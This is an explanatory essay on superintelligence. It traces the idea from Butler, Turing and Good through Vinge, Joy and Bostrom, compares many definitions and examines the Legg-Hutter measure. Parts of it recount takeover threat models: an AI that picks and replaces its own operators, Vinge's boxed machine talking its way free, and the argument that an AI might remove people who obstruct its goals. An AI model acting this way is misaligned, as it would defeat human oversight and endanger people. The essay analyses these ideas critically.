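# Superintelligence: what it means, whether experts expect it, and the argument that machines might no longer need people

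## Where the idea of superintelligence comes from

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that far outperforms people at nearly all cognitive work, from mathematics and engineering to planning and persuasion. Writers often call the machine version artificial superintelligence, or ASI. The idea that machines might overtake people is older than the computer, but for most of its history only a few mathematicians, philosophers and novelists discussed it. It is now part of large companies' plans and of a debate about whether a world with such a machine would still have a place for people.

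### What the basic words mean

AI researchers use "intelligence" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, to mean success at tasks. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered about 70 definitions, looked for common features, and settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal, so a person and a chess program are both agents. Because the definition requires a wide range of environments, a program that beats every grandmaster but can do nothing else scores poorly. Legg and Hutter conceded that no definition is objectively correct, but according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), theirs is among the closest that researchers have come to agreement.

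This definition does not require consciousness, and a machine could plan better than any person without feeling anything. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom likewise left open whether a superintelligence would have subjective experience.

The definition also leaves open which goals an agent has. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, takes intelligence to be roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and that skill can serve almost any end. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with another goal. Bostrom's example of an instrumental goal is filing a tax return. Hardly anyone wants to do it for its own sake, but most people have reason to, because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of other things they want. A final goal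 need not resemble any human one. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system roughly as capable as a person on most cognitive tasks. Some writers use a stricter definition. In *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) require that AGI be able to do any cognitive task a person can, and they complain that the literature often treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing. The distinction matters because much of the dispute is about how much time would pass between the two.

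Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. A world war with conventional weapons would be horrible, but it would not qualify because humanity could recover. Intelligent machines are arguably also intelligent life that began on Earth, so the definition might not cover a future in which they flourished and people died out. The term now usually refers to human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects.

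### Butler, Turing and Good

In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler warned, largely by analogy with evolution, that people were creating their own successors and should destroy every machine while they still could. The researcher Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2012), lists Butler's essay, *Darwin among the Machines*, first in a timeline of such arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity*.

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, the mathematician Alan Turing (1951) described how a machine might learn and improve. He reasoned that machines would not die and could become smarter by talking to one another. He thought they would soon surpass human abilities, and that people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control".

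Irving John Good was a British statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the Second World War. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the idea the form that most later writers start from. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

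The first part of Good's argument is nearly true by definition. If people can build a machine that is a better designer than they are, it should be able to build something better than itself. An intelligence explosion also requires that each round of improvement be no harder than the last, and Good offers no support for this in the passage beyond the word "unquestionably". Good also thought it more likely than not that such a machine would be built in the twentieth century, which proved wrong.

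The filmmaker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the passage often leave out the condition about docility. The condition is strange because the machine itself would have to tell people how to control it, which means they would already have to trust it. Good accepted this risk because he thought the alternative was worse. Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and Barrat connects this with the Cold War and with Good's memory of what code-breaking machines had done against Germany.

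Good's other writings are darker. Lukeprog's timeline quotes a 1959 text in which Good wrote that after the explosion nobody would need to work, that the outcome might be Utopia or extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". By 1970 he had concluded that having people control the power switch was not an adequate safeguard. The machine could recommend its own operators, make sure they were well paid and old enough not to fear for their jobs, and later replace them with robots. In the same text he pictured a world in which people "became redundant and ultimately extinct". In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat found among papers kept by Good's assistant, Good suspected that "survival" in the opening line of his 1965 paper should be "extinction". He now thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines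 from taking over.

### Vinge and Joy

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) called Good's explosion the Singularity in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Vinge used the term for the point past which existing ways of predicting the future stop working, because something more intelligent than people is driving events. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also expanded the possible routes beyond a purpose-built computer to include a large network that "woke up", a very close coupling of people with machines, and biological improvement of the human brain.

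Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence that Good had treated as one. A mind that works like a human one but much faster is only "weakly" superhuman, while a strongly superhuman mind would differ in kind. Vinge illustrated the difference with a dog's mind, which might never reach a single human insight even if it ran at enormous speed for a thousand years.

Vinge thought Good had not taken the problem of control far enough. He argued that a machine of the sort Good described would no more be humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed keeping such machines behind physical barriers or binding them with rules. In response to the first proposal, Vinge imagined a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly than the prisoner does. He had little doubt that, over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would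 come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set the prisoner free. He also argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able, and that competitors would build the more dangerous kind. Neither argument settles the matter. The prisoner already wants to get out, and the thought experiment gives no reason why a machine would.

Vinge also repeated, in parentheses, a remark of Drexler's about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms. Drexler had suggested that with technology that powerful, governments might decide they no longer needed citizens. Seven years later Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, put the idea in a headline in *Wired* magazine.

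Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn’t need us*, began with a passage that had troubled him in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The passage describes two possible outcomes if machines can do everything better than people. In the first, people rely on machines' decisions because those work out better, until the machines make all the decisions and switching them off would amount to suicide. This happens without people handing over power or machines seizing it. In the second, a small elite keeps control and everyone else is "superfluous" because nobody needs their work. Their fate then depends on the elite's character. A ruthless elite might kill them, while a kinder one might let their numbers dwindle or look after them much as people look after domestic animals. Joy learned only when he turned the page that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed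 three people. He called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning.

Joy found support for it in the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, and would bid up prices until people could no longer afford to live. Moravec expected taxes on robot labour to delay this, perhaps for a long time.

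Only the story of the ruthless elite requires anyone, human or machine, to wish people harm. The essay added to Good and Vinge the idea that a species can lose its place without malice, because others outbid it or because it has come to depend on systems it no longer understands. Joy's own case, though, rests on his chief fear, self-replication. Unlike bombs, engineered organisms, robots and microscopic machines can copy themselves, and small groups might learn to make them without rare materials or large facilities. He proposed relinquishment, a deliberate decision to leave certain kinds of knowledge alone, and cited as a precedent the American decision to give up biological weapons. The essay is therefore better evidence of how early the worry about human redundancy reached a wide public than of how a superintelligent machine would behave.

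### From Bostrom's arithmetic to company plans

Vinge had taken his date from the general trend in hardware. Bostrom tried to calculate one in a 1998 paper. He multiplied the number of neurons in the brain (about 10¹¹) by the connections each one has (5 × 10³), the signals each connection carries per second (100) and the bits in each signal (5), which put the brain's processing speed at about 10¹⁷ operations a second. Moravec's estimate, scaled up from the human retina, was a thousand times lower. If computers went on doubling in speed every 12 to 18 months, the fastest would reach Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008 and Bostrom's between 2015 and 2024.

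Bostrom then argued that superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, would follow soon after machines reached human level. AI systems would help build better ones, as in Good's argument, and faster chips would speed up existing systems. One artificial intellect could also copy a skill from another without repeating the training.

The hardware arrived on time, with IBM's Blue Gene/L passing Moravec's figure by 2005. Bostrom noted this in a postscript and added that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. Computing power alone was evidently not enough. In 2008 Bostrom put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than half. His paper had presented the case for an early arrival but had not forecast one.

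Bostrom's book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014) did more to raise the subject's standing than to change its content. Until then, most of the discussion had been in conference papers and edited volumes. Bostrom brought together existing arguments, including the claim from his 2012 paper that a system's intelligence is a poor guide to its final goals. He also argued that even if superintelligent machines were decades away, keeping them safe might be hard enough that the work had to start at once.

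Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares dropped most of the hedging in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). El Louadi and Ben Romdhane summarise its thesis as the claim that an AI which became too powerful would end up destroying humanity. The book adds to the older texts a point about how engineers now make these systems. Programmers once wrote software line by line and could read it, but today's models are produced by training on enormous quantities of text, and nobody fully understands how their abilities arise. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane reply that this opacity reflects the complexity of the networks and does not prove that a system has a strategy of its own. That is a fair point, but the opacity also makes it hard to show that a system has none.

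By the time that book appeared, interest in superintelligence had long since spread beyond philosophers. Soon after Bostrom's book came out, the entrepreneur Elon Musk gave $10 million for research on AI safety. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane report that a decade later AGI was a declared objective of Meta and OpenAI, and Meta alone planned to spend up to $72 billion on AI in 2025. By then the heads of both companies were also naming superintelligence as a goal. Sam Altman described OpenAI as a superintelligence research company in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), and Mark Zuckerberg published a letter titled *Personal Superintelligence* the next month. Bostrom had predicted in 1998 that each step toward superintelligence would be profitable and that there would be no natural place to stop.

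Good wrote of humanity becoming redundant, Kaczynski of the masses becoming superfluous, and Moravec of people who cannot afford to live. These are versions of one idea, which can be called the dispensability argument. A superintelligent system might come to need nothing from people and might not value them for their own sake. It could then have reason to remove or displace them whenever they stood in the way of its goals or held resources it could use. How seriously to take this argument depends on what counts as superintelligence, whether any such system will exist, and whether it would need people or care about them.

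## How superintelligence is defined

No definition of superintelligence has general acceptance. The business magazine Fortune (2025) pointed this out when Meta reorganised its AI work around the word.

Superintelligence loosely means an intellect that far outperforms people, but a precise definition has to settle four questions. The first is whom the machine must outperform, which could be a typical person, the best person in each field, a large organisation or all of humanity. The second and third are on what range of tasks and by how much. The fourth is whether speed and cost count, since a machine that took a century or a billion dollars to do what a person can do in an afternoon would hardly be superintelligent.

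The most important part of a definition is whom the machine is compared with. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) point out that Microsoft, OpenAI and Google define even AGI by comparison with "humans" without saying which ones. Each company's wording could refer to the best person at a task, a randomly selected person or an average, and some discussions imply a comparison with many people together or with everyone. These standards are far apart. Chess programs could beat a casual player decades before Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997.

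### Bostrom's definition and his three forms

Bostrom's 1998 definition used the best human brains as its standard, and the relevant fields included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. It excluded companies and the scientific community, even though they can do things that no individual can. Bostrom did not consider them intellects, and he noted that they do much worse than a single brain in many fields, since nobody can, for example, have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

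Bostrom's 2014 book, as quoted in *AI as IA* (2025), an essay on using AI to extend human thinking, words the definition differently. It describes an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...", replacing the comparison with the best human brains with one to "humans". Taken literally, this is a lower bar, because it is easier to greatly outperform people in general than the best of them. Good's 1965 definition was stricter, since it required a machine to far surpass any person "however clever". Bostrom called his own wording tentative. He also allowed for "domain-specific" superintelligences, which vastly outperform people in one field and are no use outside it.

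The book also describes three forms superintelligence could take. A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, the outside world would seem very slow to such a mind, which might cope by being very small or living in a virtual world. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It is good at work that can be divided into parts, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

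These forms are measured against different baselines. The speed form is compared with a typical mind, so a mind like an ordinary clerk's would count if it ran fast enough. The bar is much higher for the collective form, whose overall performance must vastly outstrip "that of any current cognitive system" across many very general domains, in the wording that the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* takes from the book. Today's scientific community does not qualify, if only because it is itself a current system, but a far larger and better organised one might. Bostrom's 1998 definition would have excluded even that larger community on principle.

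The forms also suit different tasks. In the reading-group guide's example, a person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. Bostrom uses "direct reach" for the tasks that a form is especially good at, and "indirect reach" for what it could achieve in the end. He thought that all the forms would have the same indirect reach, because any of them could eventually create the others. If he is right, whether any form is developed matters more than which comes first.

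### How large the margin must be

"Greatly exceeds" is vague, and some writers on AI safety use a finer scale for performance within a single domain. A subhuman system does worse than most people. A par-human system does about as well as most people, better in some places and worse in others. A weakly superhuman system always beats most people and usually beats everyone. A strongly superhuman system beats everyone by a significant margin. The highest level is optimal performance, which cannot be improved on. Vinge used "weakly superhuman" differently, for a human-like mind that runs faster.

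The scale's top step, optimal performance, is there because some tasks have a ceiling. Noughts and crosses always ends in a draw when both players are careful, so no machine can beat a careful child at it. On this scale, a superintelligence is therefore either strongly superhuman or optimal in each cognitive domain. A definition that required a machine to outperform people at everything would exclude every possible machine.

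A superintelligence in this sense would still make mistakes. For example, it could not count the hydrogen atoms in the Sun exactly. But no person should be able to predict that its estimate will be too low, because the machine would also have access to any reason the person had for thinking so. Similarly, if somebody can find a plan that would clearly serve the machine's goals better than the one it has chosen, that is strong evidence that it is not superintelligent.

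*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) gives a formula for a machine's margin over human experts. The tester sorts tasks into families and gives the same tasks to the machine and to teams of experts, with the same equipment and price caps. The margin for each family is m = (q_A − q_H) / (s/√n), where q_A and q_H are the average scores of the machine and the experts, s is how much the gap between their scores varies from task to task, and n is the number of tasks. The margin must reach a set threshold, such as 2, in every family.

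This test measures how sure the tester can be that the machine is better, not how much better it is. Suppose the machine leads by 1 point on average and the gap varies by 10 points from task to task. With 25 tasks, m is 0.5 and the machine fails. With 400 tasks, m is 2 and it passes, though its lead has not changed. A machine barely better than the experts could count as superintelligent if the tester used enough tasks. The definition makes this less likely in practice by also requiring the system to keep improving itself at an increasing rate and to score close to the maximum on measures of coordination and physical embodiment.

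### A ladder instead of a line

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposed a series of levels with superintelligence at the top. The paper rates a system on performance and generality. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

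Level 0 involves no AI, as with a calculator. A level 1 ("Emerging") system performs as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. Levels 2, 3 and 4 ("Competent", "Expert" and "Exceptional") require a system to reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults. A level 5 ("Superhuman") system outperforms all humans, and a general system at that level is an artificial superintelligence. The percentiles refer only to people who have the skill, so a test of English writing would leave out adults who cannot read or do not speak English fluently.

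An AGI's rating is the level it meets or exceeds on most tasks, so a Competent AGI could be superhuman at some of them. Narrow systems can also reach level 5. Morris and colleagues put AlphaFold there because it predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape better than the world's top scientists.

A revision dated September 2025 renamed level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional". It kept the authors' September 2023 ratings of ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI, so the published table doesn't show how later systems would rate.

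Physical ability adds to a system's generality on this scale but is not required. A machine could therefore qualify as superintelligent while relying on people for all repairs and fuel deliveries. It also does not have to be in use, because the scale is based on what a system could do.

The top level requires no margin, so a system that outperformed every person only slightly would reach it. Morris and colleagues also left the list of tasks open. They expected that a system would have to pass a very high percentage of any eventual test, though probably not all of it, but declined to give a figure. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the scheme does not fully specify how percentiles relate to levels and has no fixed procedure for changing the levels. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a complaint by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel that the scheme treats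 generality as all or nothing, and describes their alternative, which has five levels of generality. Google's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), concedes that existing tests lack robust comparisons with human performance. Until such comparisons exist, assigning a general system to a level is largely a matter of judgement.

Morris and colleagues also left open whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI. They suggested that the answer depends on the task. When judging whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for example, it makes little sense to compare it with a driver who has no modern safety aids, since real drivers have them.

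### Beating a whole research field

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) compares artificial superintelligence (ASI) with institutions instead of individuals. An ASI must outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and in virtually all domains of human activity. The paper places AGI at roughly the ability of a median person on most cognitive tasks. Most of its authors work at Google DeepMind, and two, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg, also co-wrote *Levels of AGI*.

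They compare a superintelligence with a well-coordinated group of tens of thousands of expert-level people who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology, textbooks and education of 2010. They liken a group of this size to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. A superintelligence would reliably outperform any such group and work faster, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. If the group had twenty thousand members, it would put in 200,000 person-years of work, and the machine would have to do better in about one year.

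The definition limits the human group to 2010 technology because human ability changes over time. People with better tools and schooling can do more, and in the extreme case they could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task. A group limited to 2010 technology could not do that within its ten years. Genewein and colleagues use "well-coordinated" to mean the best that a large group drawn from the entire human population could hypothetically achieve, whether through its most gifted member or through a team of the ideal size, so outperforming a poorly organized group does not count.

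It is unclear how far this puts the bar above the best individual. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter argued that adding scientists achieves almost nothing, citing his own unpublished count, in which significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. Another replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. They did not resolve the disagreement. If poor organisation is the main cause of the decline, an ideally coordinated field would be far more capable than any real one, and the DeepMind bar would be higher than it looks.

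Nobody could run this comparison, because nobody can assemble such a group or make its members forget what they have learned since 2010. Genewein and colleagues intend it only to mark a clear step between AGI and ASI, not as a test. They think of intelligence as a continuum, in line with Legg and Hutter's measure. They grant that a system that only matched human experts across a broad set of tasks would arguably also be a form of superintelligence, because no person is an expert in everything. They also count millions of copies of one program as a single system, whereas Bostrom in 1998 would have required a single intellect.

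Genewein and colleagues considered an alternative they call the "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is superintelligent if it does virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of people. Suppose a machine solves 90 problems out of 100, a group of experts solves 40, and the two together solve 95. The machine easily beats the experts, but it doesn't meet this definition because they still add something. The alternative is therefore harder to meet, and Genewein and colleagues think it could be much harder if AI lets people greatly amplify their own abilities.

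They rejected it partly because it could wrongly suggest that people would be obsolete. They argue that even if people could add no thinking of their own to a powerful system, it would still take people to use the system to produce results that people find useful and worthwhile. This is right about a machine that exists to serve people, because somebody has to say what is wanted and judge the result. But a machine with final goals of its own might not need people, because its results would not have to be useful to anyone.

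Most definitions of superintelligence concern ability alone, but some also include goals. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes ASI as surpassing people in virtually all domains and adds that it can potentially set its own goals. This addition makes the definition harder to use when assessing the dispensability argument, because it assumes part of what the argument has to establish.

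### Companies, campaigners and legislators

OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, gives the most demanding short definition from a company: AI "capable of outperforming the smartest humans even when they are assisted by AI" (quoted in Cyber Daily, *OpenAI ponders the risks created by AI*, 2026). Goldman (2026), reporting on the paper for Fortune, described the threshold as outperforming the smartest humans and left out the part about AI assistance.

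The omitted words change the standard considerably, depending on which AI the people have. The new system only has to beat a clever person with a somewhat outdated assistant if they have last year's model. If they have the new system, it can outperform them only when their involvement makes the result worse, which is a stricter test than the "human obsolescence" definition. OpenAI's sentence also doesn't specify a range of tasks. The company presumably means a wide range, because its *AI progress and recommendations* had already said that existing systems beat the smartest humans in some of the hardest intellectual competitions, while the April paper described the transition to superintelligence as only beginning.

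Microsoft uses the word in two senses. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, starts from a conventional definition in which AGI matches human performance at all tasks and superintelligence goes far beyond it. He then says Microsoft is building "humanist superintelligence", which works on particular problems, tends towards a single domain and has limited autonomy. His main example is a Microsoft medical system that scored 85% on the diagnostic puzzles published by the *New England Journal of Medicine*, where he says human doctors reach about 20% at most. Bostrom would call such a system domain-specific, and Morris and colleagues would call it narrow. Suleyman chose the narrow version because he thinks it is easier to control. Readers could mistake progress on it for progress towards the general kind.

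Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay that Mark Zuckerberg published in August 2026, promises "personal superintelligence". "Personal" refers to who directs the system, not how capable it is. Zuckerberg describes superintelligence as "beyond human capacity", but doesn't specify which humans he is comparing it to or by how much it would exceed them. Some of his examples are ambitious, such as discovering new drugs. Others are tasks a competent human assistant could do, such as monitoring his sleep, or planning recipes for baking with his daughter and ordering the ingredients. He also imagines everyone having a superintelligent lawyer, so the term again includes systems for a single field.

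Companies have reasons to prefer one definition over another. Fletcher and Khan call companies' definitions of AGI "political instruments" that direct attention to certain abilities and help justify existing business models. They cite leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profits, and suggest that when reaching AGI has contractual consequences, a company may have reason to delay announcing it or to keep its claims ambiguous.

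The Statement on Superintelligence, an October 2025 open letter calling for a prohibition on developing such systems, is closer to the academic definitions. It describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", but does not specify whether "all humans" means each person separately or everybody together. The law professor Simon Chesterman (2026) writes in *From Slaves to Synths?* of entities that surpass human cognition in every domain.

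US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal set a much lower threshold in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which they introduced in September 2025. Its definition of artificial superintelligence covers AI that can work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, matches or exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains, and could modify itself in ways that escape human control. It also covers systems that could easily be adapted to do all this. Most researchers call AI that only matches human performance AGI. Legislators have good reason to use the lower threshold, because a rule that applied only to machines able to outdo whole research fields would probably come too late.

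| Definition | Whom the system must beat | Range of tasks | Margin | Speed or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Any person, however clever | All intellectual activities | Far surpasses | Not specified |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | Practically every field | Much smarter | Not specified |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Humans | Virtually all domains of interest | Greatly exceeds | Not specified |
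| Single-domain scale | All humans | Every cognitive domain | Significant, unless performance is already optimal | Not specified |
| Morris and colleagues, level 5 | 100% of humans | Most of a wide range of non-physical tasks | Any | Not specified |
| *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* | Teams of experts | Every family of tasks tested | Statistically significant | Equal price caps |
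| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts with 2010 technology | Virtually all human activity | Reliably better | About a tenth of the time or less |
| Genewein and colleagues, rejected alternative | The same system with a large group of people helping | General intelligence | Help adds virtually nothing | Not specified |
| Suleyman, general sense | Human performance | All tasks | Far beyond | Not specified |
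| OpenAI, 2026 | The smartest humans, assisted by AI | Not specified | Any | Not specified |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Significant | Not specified |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, 2025 | Humans | Most domains | Matching is enough | Not specified |

### One system, three verdicts

OpenAI's leading models of 2026 illustrate how much depends on the comparison. Treating them as a single system is generous, but it keeps the example simple. Genewein and colleagues mention that these models proved that the equations of fluid flow, with an outside force applied, can break down in finite time. The models also wrote hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, many in a form that a computer can check. According to the same paper, they found nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, the widely used operating system, that would let a user gain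 powers they should not have, and drafted the patches.

Bostrom's speed form compares the system with a typical mind. A typical adult could do none of these things in a lifetime, and the system also handles ordinary writing and office work in seconds. It arguably already qualifies for work done in text and code. A sceptic could reply that a typical mind can also learn an unfamiliar job over several months and deal with whatever goes wrong, and that the system would have to do all of this faster too.

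The answer changes if the system is compared with every living person. On the scale defined by Morris and colleagues, it could earn a superhuman rating for parts of mathematics and for finding security flaws. But its overall rating depends on the minimum level it reaches across most cognitive tasks, and that level is not superhuman. Genewein and colleagues write that current models are superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be AGI, let alone ASI.

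The system is even further from outperforming tens of thousands of coordinated experts, the standard DeepMind uses. It may have met that standard on one problem, the fluid-flow proof. Specialists had long sought such a result, and a huge, ideally organised group of mathematicians with 2010 computers might have failed to find it in ten years. But the standard applies to virtually everything people do, and no AI system has outdone the pharmaceutical industry at developing medicines or a large manufacturer at running factories.

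A definition with a strict price cap could change even the first of these verdicts, because Genewein and colleagues describe feats like these as possible only at steep cost. They estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year. At a fourfold annual drop, a task that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. A system could fail a price-capped definition today and pass it a few years later without becoming better at anything.

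## Whether intelligence fits on a single scale

Nearly every definition of superintelligence assumes that one system can be more intelligent than another overall. According to *AI as IA*, the usual account starts from general human intelligence and treats superintelligence as "more of the same". It is easy enough to compare two systems at one task, but an overall comparison requires combining results from very different tasks, and different ways of combining them can produce different rankings.

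### The Legg-Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter made the most ambitious attempt at a single scale in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), where they turned their definition of intelligence into a formula. Each time an agent acts in their set-up, the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number showing how well the agent is doing. In one example, the environment tosses two coins and the agent earns a dollar for correctly guessing the number of heads. Always guessing one head works well with fair coins, but a more intelligent agent would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess.

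The agent's intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, which the rules cap at 1. The sum runs over every computable environment, meaning every one whose behaviour a computer program can describe. K is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of its shortest description. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long random string usually has no short description at all.

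The factor 2^(−K) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of description halves it, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts for about a thousandth as much. Some unequal weighting is unavoidable because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments on the basis of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests also reward this preference. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58 as the next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the measure.

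The formula gives higher scores for broader ability, so a crude program that records which actions have worked in the past would outscore Deep Blue by exploiting simple patterns almost everywhere. Legg and Hutter did not know how people would score, but they wondered whether some learning programs might do about as well, since much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from the senses.

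AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, gets the highest possible score. It starts by treating every computable environment as one it might be in, giving simpler ones more weight. It rules out those that its observations contradict, then chooses the action with the highest expected reward across all the futures that remain possible. No computer can run AIXI, partly because no program can calculate K for every environment. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) therefore calls it more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm. Genewein and colleagues place it at the far end of their continuum of intelligence, a point that real systems can approach but never reach.

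AIXI has the best weighted average, but other agents can beat it at particular jobs. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that an agent which starts with knowledge of Earth would do better on Earth, and that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI. Genewein and colleagues answer that a fair comparison would first give AIXI the other system's training data. They accept that even then a more specialised system might win on a particular set of tests.

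### How the weights decide the ranking

Suppose there are only three environments, with descriptions of one, two and three bits, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. System A scores 1 in the simplest environment and 0 in the others. System B scores 0 in the simplest and 0.9 in each of the others. A's total is 0.5 and B's is about 0.34, so A ranks as more intelligent. If the weights are reversed, with 1/8 for the first environment and 1/2 for the third, the same systems total about 0.13 for A and 0.68 for B, so B ranks as more intelligent.

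The weights could be reversed because the length of a description depends on the language. A programming language with a built-in command for chess can describe chess very briefly. In the formula, the language comes from a "reference machine", an idealised computer that runs the descriptions as programs, and the definition of intelligence does not specify which machine to use.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the choice of reference machine can matter. They designed one that gives great weight to an environment where an agent that ever departs from a chosen pattern of behaviour gets no further reward. An AIXI built on that machine follows the pattern for as long as it expects even a small reward from doing so. If the pattern is bad, this AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on the original measure. With another choice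 of machine, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence, which Hutter co-invented, is "entirely subjective".

Defenders of the measure can point out that switching reference machines changes K by at most a constant, because any machine can simulate any other by running a translation program of fixed length. Legg and Hutter expected this constant to be small for reasonable machines. But K is in an exponent, so a ten-bit change multiplies or divides an environment's weight by 1,024, and a much smaller change in weight flips the toy ranking.

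They can also object that the machines in these proofs are unnatural because those machines give very short descriptions to very strange environments. Leike and Hutter agree, but nobody has found a satisfactory test of naturalness. One researcher tried to rank machines by how easily they imitate one another and found that the calculation never settles on an answer. Requiring short translations to and from a standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to choose the standard machine.

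Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, concede that the choice may matter in practice. They suggest that the remedy may be training systems on as much data from interesting sources as possible. They also mention restricting the measure to tasks that interest people now or will in the future. Either approach would make the scale more useful, but people's interests would then help determine what counts as intelligent.

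### What a practical index shows

Companies and researchers compare AI models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. The research group Epoch AI combines many of them into the Epoch Capabilities Index. It lists 41 benchmarks and works out their relative difficulty from the results of models tested on more than one. The method gives each model a single number for ability. As that number rises, the model's expected score on each benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve. Researchers can therefore compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

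The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, at 130 and 150, and there is no maximum. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, beating the 169 scored by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The index now also gives the probability that one model is more capable than another. It gives Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than the older Claude Fable 5.1.

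The case for using a single number is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Even for benchmarks from different categories, the figure was 0.68. Epoch AI cautions that comparing models released years apart inflates these figures, because newer models are better at almost everything. Studies have also found different numbers of abilities behind the scores. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts one study that found a single general factor with another that found three, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

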